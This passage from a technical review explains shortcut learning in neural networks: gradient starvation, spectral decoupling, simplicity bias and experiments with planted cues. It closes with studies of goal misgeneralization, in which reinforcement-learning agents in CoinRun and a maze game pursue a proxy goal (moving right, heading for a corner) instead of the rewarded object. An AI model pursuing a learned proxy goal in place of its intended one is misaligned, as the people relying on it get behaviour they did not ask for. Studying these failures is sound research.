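The same analysis suggests a remedy. Ordinary *weight decay* adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ now sets the size of the penalty. At the end of training, the margin on example i then satisfies

m_i = (1/λ) Σ_j K_ij g_j

where g_j is the probability of the wrong label on example j. The matrix K = U S² Uᵀ is the *tangent kernel* of the network, with signs adjusted for the labels. Its entry K_ij measures how much a step of training on example j improves the output on example i. These entries couple the examples, so a strong feature that many of them share can raise all their margins and use up their learning signal.

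*Spectral decoupling* penalizes the outputs instead, by (λ/2)‖ŷ‖². The strengths then cancel out of the equation, which becomes

m_i = g_i / λ

Each example's margin no longer depends on the other examples, and all the margins settle at the same value, about 3.4 if λ is 0.01. A strong feature can no longer push some margins far above the rest. The cancellation requires a network that can produce any set of outputs on its training examples, which a wide enough network can do.

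Pezeshki and colleagues compared spectral decoupling with ordinary training on several image collections.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to cause mistakes | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, images altered to cause mistakes | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Colored digits, color mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
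| Celebrity photographs, average | 94.61% | 91.64% |
| Celebrity photographs, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |

The colored digits came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. The label marked whether the digit was at least 5, and the digit's color usually agreed with the label in training and usually disagreed in the test. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the color. When the researchers removed the digits and left only misleading color, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident in these answers than the ordinary network, which was completely confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the color when both were present.

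This test does not isolate starvation, because even an ideal predictor of the training labels would have followed the color. The researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicted them only 75% of the time, while color predicted them 80% or 90% of the time. They also tuned every method on the test images, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

The celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset are a better example of a model underusing a sufficient cue. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, which is visible in the image, but blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. A modified form of spectral decoupling, with four adjustable numbers, more than doubled accuracy on blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy, while average accuracy fell by three points.

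Spectral decoupling cannot help in the linear example, because all the margins are already equal and any penalty on the output moves the weights along the same direction, (3, 1). With the penalty, the margin stops growing at 3.4, but the larger cue still contributes nine tenths of it.

### When the proxy is sometimes wrong

A model can still rely on a proxy when its training data includes a few conflict inputs, where only the intended cue is right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input contained an intended cue of size 1 that always matched the label, a proxy of size 10 that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers. The model labeled all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the proxy was wrong 90% of the time.

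The model had fitted the exceptions using the random numbers, much as the multi-view network memorizes its single-view examples. Puli and colleagues trace this to the solution that gradient descent approaches when a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly. This *max-margin* solution has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A cue of size 10 needs only a tenth of the weight a cue of size 1 needs for the same margin, so relying on the larger cue, the proxy, keeps the weights small. They prove that the model depends more on the proxy than on the intended cue if the proxy is large enough, the exceptions are few, and there are enough random numbers to memorize them. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

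Puli and colleagues propose rewarding equal margins instead of large ones. Relying on the proxy raises the margin on most examples and lowers it on the exceptions. When there are more examples than weights, the margins can all be equal only if the model ignores both the proxy and the random numbers. Puli and colleagues designed several loss functions that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. Training with these functions reduced reliance on proxies in several vision and language tasks.

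The same competition occurs in a network that can construct new features, which a linear model cannot do. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network. The intended cue is whether two of the input's numbers have different signs. Neither number is informative alone, so the network must learn to combine them. A third number, the proxy, matches the label in all but a small share of examples. Each training step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing the exceptions.

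LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network's reliance on the proxy grows exponentially early in training. The margins on most examples then become large, which suppresses learning of the intended cue. After about as much training as it would need to learn the intended cue without a proxy, the network labels nearly all ordinary examples correctly and nearly all conflict inputs incorrectly.

The proof requires the share of conflict inputs to shrink toward zero as the inputs gain more dimensions. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the intended cue. It also retains the proxy, with separate groups of neurons handling the two cues. Starvation may therefore delay learning of the intended cue for a long time rather than prevent it permanently, provided that conflict inputs keep supplying a gradient.

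### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The tangent kernel also gives a way to rank cues by how fast a network learns them. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output that training can adjust independently of one another under squared-error loss, and the *eigenvalue* λ_i of each gives its speed. The remaining error in pattern i shrinks as

e^(−ηλ_i t)

where η is the learning rate and t is time. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work out the eigenfunctions for a linear network whose data fall into clusters, such as birds over water and birds over land. A direction that points toward a cluster with many examples has a large eigenvalue. If most waterbirds appear over water, the network therefore learns the direction associated with that combination first.

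Learning speed alone doesn't explain why a proxy would still dominate after training has converged. Lim and colleagues find that the reason is variation within the clusters. Suppose that the cluster centers are at right angles to one another, and that cluster k has a share π_k of the examples and a center at distance r_k from zero. If every cluster has the same variance σ² in each direction, the size of the weight on direction k after training is

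w_k = π_k r_k / (σ² + π_k r_k²)

When the variance is zero, the shares cancel and each weight is 1/r_k, so a rare cluster has as much influence as a common one at the same distance. When the variance is above zero, the common cluster has more influence. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, distances of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91.

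An experiment on colored digits supports the same conclusion. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that adding random noise to the images made a network rely more on color, although the noise carried no information about the label.

The result for clusters also limits what spectral decoupling can do. Lim and colleagues prove that as the output penalty grows, the linear network's relative weights approach those it would learn from squared-error loss. A strong penalty keeps margins small, where the cross-entropy loss is nearly linear, and a linear loss plus a squared penalty is equivalent to a squared error with a small target. Squared-error training favors the common cluster, so strong spectral decoupling does too. A preference for large margins therefore cannot be the only cause of reliance on proxies.

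This does not contradict the earlier proof that the penalty uncouples the examples. That proof assumes a network that can produce any outputs on its training set, but Lim and colleagues consider a linear network with practically unlimited data, and such a network cannot fit every example's noise.

To test whether the theory extends to real images, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a collection in which 95% of the birds appear against their usual background. They defined a labeling's availability as how closely it aligned with the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. The labelings that followed the proxy were more available than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues had found those labelings by inspecting the network's predictions, so their closer alignment is not surprising. Their test with a small patch in the corner of handwritten digits gives clearer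 evidence. Enlarging the patch from one pixel to a square of 49 pixels raised its availability.

### How the optimizer changes the order

These results mostly assume plain gradient descent, and other training methods can weight the same cues differently. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. In the linear example, this would make the two weights grow equally. The cues would then contribute in the ratio 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so the larger cue would still determine the model's output on the conflict input.

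Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study Muon, a newer optimizer used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon makes the singular values of each weight matrix update about equal. In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at once and at the same speed.

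The researchers then trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which the position of one added pixel also gave the label. When the pixel and the digit disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent followed the digit more often, and the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Both networks were trained on the same data, so the difference came from the optimizer alone.

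When the pixel was faint, gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, but when it was bright, Muon's peak was higher. Learning the strongest feature first favors the intended cue only if that cue is the strongest.

Batch size may also affect which cue a network learns. Li, Gai and Zhang model training as a game in which each example supports either the intended cue or the proxy. They prove that computing each step from the full dataset favors the proxy, while the randomness of small batches favors the intended cue. The proof assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each cue. In their experiment on colored digits, small batches raised test accuracy from 97.10% to 98.06%. However, the test images had the same mixture of colors as the training images, so this gain is weak evidence of which cue the network would follow if the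 two conflicted.

### When more data repays a longer rule

The compression account of Marty and colleagues also predicts when a network should change rules. If the intended rule is longer but more accurate than the proxy rule, the switch should come once the number of training examples exceeds

N* = (L_intended − L_proxy) / (D_proxy − D_intended)

L is the length of a rule, and D is the number of extra bits it needs per example. Suppose a digit's shape always gives the label, while its color does so 75% of the time. Predicting from color then needs 0.81 extra bits per example. If the rule for shape were 2,000 bits longer than the rule for color, the switch from color to shape would come at about 2,500 examples. If color always gave the label too, neither rule would need extra bits, so the denominator would be zero and no amount of data would produce a switch.

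Marty and colleagues tested the account on colored digits, using small networks with two hidden layers. As predicted, the networks relied on color with little data and on shape with more.

In another series of tests, more data had the opposite effect. Shape gave the right label only 85% of the time. The meaning of the colors differed between two groups of images, and a watermark, a pattern of pixels along the right edge, identified the group. Using the watermark required memorizing 50 patterns for each group, but together with the color it gave the label exactly. The networks relied on shape when the training set was of intermediate size and switched to the watermark when it was larger. A long rule that is accurate in training can therefore also be a proxy, and collecting more data of the same kind may lead a model to rely on it.

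Across many settings of cue reliability and watermark complexity, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. To estimate the length of a rule, the researchers trained the same type of network on growing datasets in which only one cue was informative, and added up its loss before it learned that cue. A "short" rule is one that the network learns from few examples. The high correlation shows that one can predict the outcome of competition between cues from how the network learns each cue separately, but it doesn't explain why color is easier for the network than shape.

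Under both the compression account and gradient starvation, a network learns an easy proxy first, and the intended cue needs conflict inputs to overtake it. The two accounts differ on how the change happens. An ideal compressor would drop the color entirely at the switching point, but the networks shifted gradually and used both cues for a while. This behavior is closer to the graded reliance in the linear example and to the separate groups of neurons that LaBonte and Muthukumar describe.

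The accounts also seem to conflict on Puli's linear model, which kept relying on the proxy although the intended cue was both perfect and simple. Much of the conflict disappears because Puli's theorem applies only when the exceptions to the proxy are few compared with the random input dimensions available for memorizing them. If the dataset grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed, the exceptions eventually become too numerous and the theorem no longer applies. That is also when a compressor would need fewer bits to encode the intended rule than to memorize the exceptions one by one.

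The linear network of Lim and colleagues is a harder case, because it favors the common cluster even with unlimited data. It has already learned the linear rule with the lowest squared error, which uses the proxy, and more data can move a model to a better rule only if the model can express one.

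## Experiments with classifiers: predictivity against ease of learning

In theory, a network should rely on whichever cue it learns most easily, even if another cue predicts the label equally well or better. Experimenters test this by adding cues to the training data and varying two properties of each cue separately. A cue's *predictivity* is the share of training examples in which it points to the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it. Availability is harder to measure than predictivity, and each group of researchers has used its own proxy for it.

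### Redundant colors, shapes and textures

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. From these images they built training sets in which two properties always went together, while the third varied independently. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, with texture varying freely. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on these sets.

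To find out what a trained network represented, they froze its weights and trained a *linear decoder*, a single layer that predicts color, shape or texture from the activity in the network's upper layers. When two cues were redundant, color was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture, in both network designs. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights, from which a decoder could identify color perfectly.

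Training also made some useful cues harder to decode. When color and shape were redundant, shape was less decodable in parts of AlexNet after training than before, when the weights were random. Gradient starvation doesn't explain this decrease.

A network may not use a cue that can be decoded from it, and color's high score after training partly reflects its perfect score beforehand. Hermann and Lampinen measured use directly in a second experiment, with 32-bit inputs. Half of the bits carried an easy cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue that requires an XOR computation. They tested a five-layer network's reliance on each cue by making the other one uninformative. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue agreed with the label only 80% of the time. A decoder could read the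 easy cue fairly well even when that cue was useless for the task, but it could read the hard cue reliably only when the network used it.

Easy cues also made separately trained networks more alike. The internal representations of two networks trained to recognize shape had an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.41 for two networks trained on the harder texture task. This suggests that networks trained from different seeds would rely on the same proxy if it is highly available.

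### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the difference between the cues much larger. (This is Harshay Shah, not the Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization*.) They stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck.

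They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which breaks the link between that half and the label but keeps the half realistic. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, had learned to label the original images perfectly. Randomizing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomizing the photographs barely changed their accuracy or confidence. The photographs were also predictive, since a GoogLeNet trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

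That figure is below 100%, so the digit was slightly more useful to the networks as well as easier to learn. Artificial data removed this ambiguity. Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as that cue allows. A linear cue needs one piece, and a *k-slab* cue, whose values alternate between the classes in k bands, needs k − 1. A network given one linear cue and 249 five-slab cues, all perfectly predictive, used only the linear one.

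The preference persisted when the simple cue was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear cue was right 95% of the time and every seven-slab cue was always right. Fully connected networks of six sizes reached 94% to 95% on test data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers randomized the linear cue. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, more than the linear cue alone could provide, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions, as Puli's linear model did. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when trained without the linear cue.

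Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, a linear cue and a three-slab cue. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear cue are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, and the weights on the slab cue have hardly changed. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1. The learning signal for the second cue can therefore fall to zero, whereas under cross-entropy it only shrinks.

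Averaging several networks did not recover the complex cues. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, an ensemble recovers missing views because networks trained from different seeds learn different ones. When one cue is far easier to learn than the rest, every network learns that one, so their average relies on the other cues no more than each network does.

### Making a network use the photographs

A network can learn to use the CIFAR half if training prevents it from relying on the easier half. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer network on the same joined images in successive rounds. After each round, he applied singular value decomposition to every weight matrix and stored the input directions with the largest singular values, typically the top three. He then restarted from new random weights and removed all the directions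 stored so far from the weights and from every later update.

Yunis tested each network by replacing one half of an image, either the digit or the photograph, with the same half from an image of the other class. In the first rounds, replacing the digit caused errors on nearly all images, and replacing the photograph made no difference. In late rounds, replacing the photograph caused errors on more than 70% of images. The leading directions of the first layer also looked like digit detectors at first, and they responded to the photograph only after many rounds.

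Yunis's results are consistent with the earlier finding. Shah and colleagues studied which cue ordinary training selects, and Yunis's first round, which used ordinary training, selected the same cue. His later rounds show that the network could use the photographs but that the easier cue had kept it from doing so. Networks he trained with Muon but without such blocking did not learn the photographs either.

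The method is limited as a remedy because it removes whatever the network learns first, whether or not the designer intended the network to use it. It would therefore remove the intended cue if that were the easier one to learn. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell in later rounds, as the networks had to rely on the harder photographs. The method hardly helped with larger image classifiers. When Yunis combined the features of several networks and tested them on a new dataset, networks trained with his method reached 30.4%, while networks that differed only in their seeds reached 29.8%.

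### A generator with two adjustable cues

Digits and photographs differ in too many ways to show how much availability it takes to outweigh a given loss of predictivity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built a generator that varies the two separately. It draws a label y, either +1 or −1, and two numbers: z_s for the proxy cue and z_c for the intended cue. Each number follows a bell curve with mean yμ and variance 1, and the two have a covariance σ within each class. The sign of each number is its guess at the label, so its predictivity is

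ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)) = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2))

where erf is the error function. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 requires 1.04. The generator then places both cues in an input of 100 numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The *amplification* α sets a cue's size in the input without changing its predictivity. *Nesting* also alters availability, by passing a cue through random nonlinear layers that the model must learn to undo.

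Since both cues carry information, even an ideal classifier uses the proxy to some extent. The ideal rule for this generator answers with the sign of

(μ_s − σμ_c) z_s + (μ_c − σμ_s) z_c

With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and the experiments' covariance of 0.6, the two weights are 0.27 and 0.66. Amplification (α) doesn't appear in the rule, so any effect it has on a model's answers is a departure from the ideal.

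To measure that departure, Hermann and colleagues gave each trained model 900 inputs that covered a grid of values of the two cues, and computed

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of inputs and ŷ is the model's answer, coded as 1 or 0. The result is +1 for a model that follows only the proxy and −1 for one that follows only the intended cue. The *shortcut bias* is the model's reliance minus that of the ideal classifier. A bias of zero therefore doesn't mean that a model follows the intended cue. If the two cues are equally predictive, an unbiased model gives them equal weight, and its answers on conflict inputs depend on which cue happens to be stronger.

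The main experiments used networks with eight layers and averaged ten runs per setting. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification they also preferred a less predictive proxy, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The design of the network mattered too:

- With a proxy 64 times larger than the intended cue and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks were more biased.
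- With equal predictivity and a proxy 32 times larger, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than otherwise identical linear networks.
- A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.
- Networks preferred a cue under little nesting to one under more.

### Why noise leaves a linear model little choice

Linear models showed almost no bias, whereas the linear model in the worked example with inputs (3y, y) relied mostly on the larger cue. The results differ because both cues in the worked example predicted the label perfectly. Any weights that make 3w₁ + w₂ large enough bring the loss close to zero, so there are many equally good solutions, and gradient descent ends up at one that favors the larger cue.

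When noise in the cues makes the classes overlap, no linear rule labels every example correctly, and the average loss has a single minimum in the directions that the cues occupy. Multiplying a cue by 64 divides its best weight by 64 and leaves the answers unchanged. A linear model may approach this minimum slowly and rely more on the larger cue if training stops early, but with enough training it reaches the same rule at any amplification. Puli's linear model kept its preference because its intended cue predicted the label perfectly, which again left many solutions.

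Noise constrains a nonlinear network less than a linear one, because a nonlinear network can fit the exceptions to a cue in many ways, including by memorizing them. Many different rules therefore come close to the lowest training loss. This is a plausible reason for the bias in the nonlinear networks, though the experiments do not isolate it.

### What the kernel theorems establish

Hermann and colleagues give another explanation, based on the tangent kernel of a very wide two-layer network. They write the network's prediction in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions, multiply the size of cue i by b_i, and calculate the *alignment* γ between the old and new predictions. An alignment of 1 means the two predictions differ at most by a positive scale factor. The *sensitivity* ζ_i is the m-th derivative of γ with respect to b_i at b_i = 1. They call the network biased toward the more amplified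 cue if that cue has the larger sensitivity at the lowest order m where the two cues' sensitivities differ.

By Theorem 3, the two sensitivities are equal at every order in a linear network. By Theorem 4, they are equal in a ReLU network for orders one to eight, and at the ninth

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / ‖Aμ‖¹⁸

where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications, and ‖Aμ‖² = a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂². For equally predictive cues, the sign always favors the larger one. The two theorems thus match the experiments, but for reasons that give them little explanatory weight.

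Theorem 3 follows from the way the alignment handles scaling. The linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so changing a cue's size can only multiply the whole prediction by a constant. Normalization removes the constant, γ stays at 1 and every derivative is zero. The prediction itself still depends on cue size, because it is proportional to

a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂

With equal μ and sizes of 3 and 1, the first cue gets nine times the weight of the second, as in the worked example. The theorem therefore shows that this measure cannot detect the difference in how a linear network treats large and small cues, not that the network treats them alike.

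The effect in Theorem 4 is real but extremely small. With the same sizes and equal predictivity, the alignment calculated from the two eigenfunctions of the ReLU kernel falls by about 5 × 10⁻⁸ when the larger cue is halved and by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ when the smaller one is halved. Because the alignment depends only on the ratio of b₁ to b₂, the order reverses when a cue is doubled instead, and the smaller cue then has the larger effect. This difference cannot account for a shortcut bias of 0.53, since it first appears in the ninth derivative and its meaning changes with the direction of the adjustment.

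The proof also relies on two approximations. It replaces part of the ReLU kernel with a quadratic function, and it lets the spread of each class shrink toward zero. The first seems harmless, because the exact kernel gave the same pattern of signs in simulations with 50 training examples. The second matters more, because both cues become perfectly predictive when the classes have no spread. Then μ no longer measures predictivity and is just another factor in a cue's size, so the formula contains a and μ only as products. Hermann and colleagues criticize the notion of strength in *Gradient Starvation* for mixing predictivity with availability, but their own theorem also mixes them in this limit. Their simulations kept a standard deviation of 0.01, so the cues were still practically perfect. The theorems therefore add little to the evidence from trained networks that nonlinearity increases bias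 when the cues are noisy.

### Object size and image backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues also used the same generator to make images in which the proxy was a circle and the intended cue was a square. Each cue's value set the color of its shape, and the shape's size replaced amplification. ResNet-18 networks became more biased toward the circle as it grew from the same area as the square to five times that area. When the circle was four times larger, they were biased toward it even when it was less predictive than the square.

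Networks may rely on backgrounds because the background usually fills more of a photograph than the object does. Hermann and colleagues tested this with the Waterbirds images, which show cut-out birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on conflict images, such as a waterbird on land, fell sharply, and much faster than that of a statistically ideal classifier. The result was similar for celebrity photographs labeled "attractive" or not, with a smile as the second cue.

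Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background, removing the background's color, filtering out its fine detail or adding noise to it made networks more accurate on conflict images. The researchers trained at least 500 models for each type of change. The pattern also held in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and given only a new output layer, although pretraining reduced the reliance on backgrounds.

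These are the best controlled results on realistic images, because the bird and its predictivity stayed the same while the background changed. Enlarging the bird is the exception, because it makes the intended cue easier to see and also shrinks the background, which is the proxy. The comparison with an ideal classifier is less clear than with the artificial data. A network had at most about 1,200 images from which to learn to tell birds apart, so some of its reliance on the background may reflect a shortage of examples.

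### Architecture and the amount of data

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares three kinds of network on four image collections with planted proxies. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, relied on the proxies most. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, came second, and convolutional networks relied on the proxies least. Higher learning rates increased the reliance.

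Larger pretrained models show a related but less consistent difference. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They gradually blended one image into another, changing only the coarse structure or only the fine detail, and measured how much the output changed. They interpret a high ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity as a preference for simple functions. After further training on a classification task, the ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for a ResNet-50 and 0.57 for a ResNet-101. The two ResNets differed by a factor of about 2.8, while the transformer and the ResNet-50 differed by a factor of 2. Coarse structure also isn't necessarily a proxy, since an object's outline is coarse too.

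*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) makes a more exact comparison by planting cues that are hard for any network to learn. Each cue is a string of d bits, and its value depends on the *parity* of a hidden half of them, which is whether the number of ones in that half is odd or even. No single bit gives any information about the value. Longer strings make a cue less available, and flipping the value at random in some examples makes the cue less predictive.

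Paren trained small transformers of the type used for language, and MLPs, on such data. The transformers tolerated noisy cues better, while the MLPs often memorized the noise. The MLPs did better with long strings, learning longer cues as their training sets grew, which the transformers often failed to do. In the fixed-budget experiments, more varied data even made the transformers worse. The table gives their accuracy on a single noiseless cue of 18 bits.

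| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Steps in proportion to data: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

The transformer memorized its training set of 2,400 examples in 10,000 steps, but could not fit even the training set in the same number of steps when it had 80,000 examples. Increasing the number of steps with the size of the training set fixed the problem for this cue, although at 22 bits the transformer still took longer to learn the largest training set than a smaller one.

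Paren also tested models on data with several predictive cues. In one dataset, five short cues were each right 60% of the time, and one longer cue was always right. If the short cues err independently, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time, so learning the long cue would greatly improve a model's accuracy. But when the long cue had 10 or more bits, MLPs and transformers trained on 8,000 examples both reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training set without learning to use it. (The threshold was 14 bits when the short cues had only two bits each.) They must have memorized many examples instead. When every training step used fresh examples, which made memorizing impossible, the MLPs improved but the transformers often got worse.

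With only two cues, both kinds of network used the better one in every setting with 80,000 or more examples, provided the transformers' training time grew with the data. This fits the compression account, in which more data favors a longer but more accurate rule. But that account describes an ideal learner, and the six-cue results show that a network may not find the better rule in the available training time.

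The architectures were compared under less controlled conditions than the cues. At equal width, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and they were trained with a different learning rate and with dropout and weight decay, so the differences in results can't be attributed to architecture alone. Parity is also an unusually harsh test, because a network that has found all but one of the relevant bits has still learned nothing useful, whereas finding even part of a bird's outline can raise accuracy above chance.

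### From planted cues to natural ones

Researchers plant cues partly because nobody has a general definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier researchers used partly artificial images because features are easier to define in them. In the joined images, a border separates the digit from the photograph. A natural photograph has no such border between an animal's shape and its texture, and changing one often changes the other.

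When researchers do not know how the cues were constructed, they have to measure availability from the model and the data, which makes it hard to separate from predictivity. When Lim and colleagues made a proxy agree more often with the true label, their kernel-based measure of its availability rose as well. On a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds and two proxies, their measure also failed to detect the second proxy, which the network learned more slowly than the true label early in training. Paren expects the rival measures of simplicity to be highly correlated in practice, but this is largely untested for natural images. As Li, Gai and Zhang point out, a cue is a shortcut only in comparison with another cue, so measuring one cue alone cannot show which of two cues a model will rely on.

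The planted cues in a pair also tend to differ greatly in how easy they are to learn. A handwritten zero is far easier to recognize than a car, and the experimenter chose the 64-fold difference in amplification. Such experiments establish that availability can outweigh predictivity, and they show the direction of each factor's effect. They do not show how often the intended cue in a natural dataset is the harder one to learn, or how large the gap typically is.

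Randomizing a cue is the most decisive test in these studies, but it requires knowing the cue in advance. Shah and colleagues could swap the digits because they had added them. In a set of medical scans, the proxy might be a hospital's scanner settings or a faint mark at the edge of the image, and a researcher who suspects neither will not randomize them.

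## Experiments in which agents pursued the wrong goal

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. It used video games, in which a researcher knows exactly what earns reward and can separate it from its proxies by moving an object. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so they could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

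The researchers expected an agent to learn a proxy if it is simpler than the rewarded event, if it occurs more often (a *denser* signal), or if the rewarded event is hard to predict without it. Chance could also explain the choice, since in the multi-view theory the initial weights determine which of several equally strong cues a model learns. Testing any of these explanations requires varying one factor while holding the others fixed. Few of the experiments on agents did this, so they are better evidence that agents can learn a wrong goal than of why they learn it.

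### A coin at the end of the level

For the CoinRun test, Koch's group moved the coin from the far right to a random accessible spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally collected the coin only when it lay in their way.

The competing cues are the coin, which the agent has to find in the image, and the rightward direction, which is the same in every level. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on the direction because "move right" is such a simple rule for choosing actions. The idea that agents rely on the easier cue is consistent with the similar results across training seeds, which chance would not explain. But the researchers did not test this idea, because they did not vary how easy either cue was to learn.

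They varied how often the two cues conflicted in training by placing the coin at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even at 2%, agents reached the end without the coin in roughly two thirds fewer test levels, although they died or got stuck more often. Conflicting examples had a much weaker effect on Puli's linear classifier, which memorized the exceptions to its proxy. The difference is probably because the agent keeps meeting misplaced coins in new surroundings, which gives it less opportunity to memorize the exceptions, and because it loses the entire reward if it runs past the coin. Researchers have since tried to find such conflicts automatically during training, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

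It is less clear whether the original agent ignored the coin completely. An agent can collect an invisible coin only by accident, so invisible coins provide a baseline. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent beat this baseline when the coin was visible, so the coin had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds, testing each agent on 1,000 episodes, and found nearly identical rewards with visible and invisible coins. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so both results may be correct for the agents they describe.

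Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a retrained *CoinRun* agent with a script that randomly alternated between moving right and jumping or moving diagonally right. Over 50,000 test levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% and the script in 55.50%. The gap is too large to be sampling error, but coin-seeking may not be the cause. The agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. The invisible coin is a better control because it leaves the agent's other skills unchanged. In one level, Armstrong's agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in plain view behind it. Together, the three comparisons suggest that the coin had little or no influence.

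### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In a second game, the agent earns its reward by reaching cheese in a maze. Koch's group always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, following a suggestion by Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

The cues are again an object and a position. Koch and colleagues explain the result in the same way as in CoinRun, but the explanation is less convincing here because the agent can't reach the corner of a maze by repeating one action. It must find its way through the passages. Perhaps the corner was easier because a network with a fixed destination never has to locate the cheese, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

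Langosco's group then trained 15 networks with the cheese placed at random within the top right n × n squares of the maze, with n running from 1 to 15 on a grid 25 squares wide. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested these networks in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Widening the training region weakened the networks' tendency to head for the corner but did not remove it. The networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the corner region. The other 13 sometimes did, but they were all less likely to reach the cheese the farther it was from the top right corner.

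Mini's group looked most closely at the network with n = 5. They collected 5,239 test runs in mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split, leaving out those with cheese in the corner region. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. So this network, a standard example of goal misgeneralization, followed the intended cue in most runs where the paths split.

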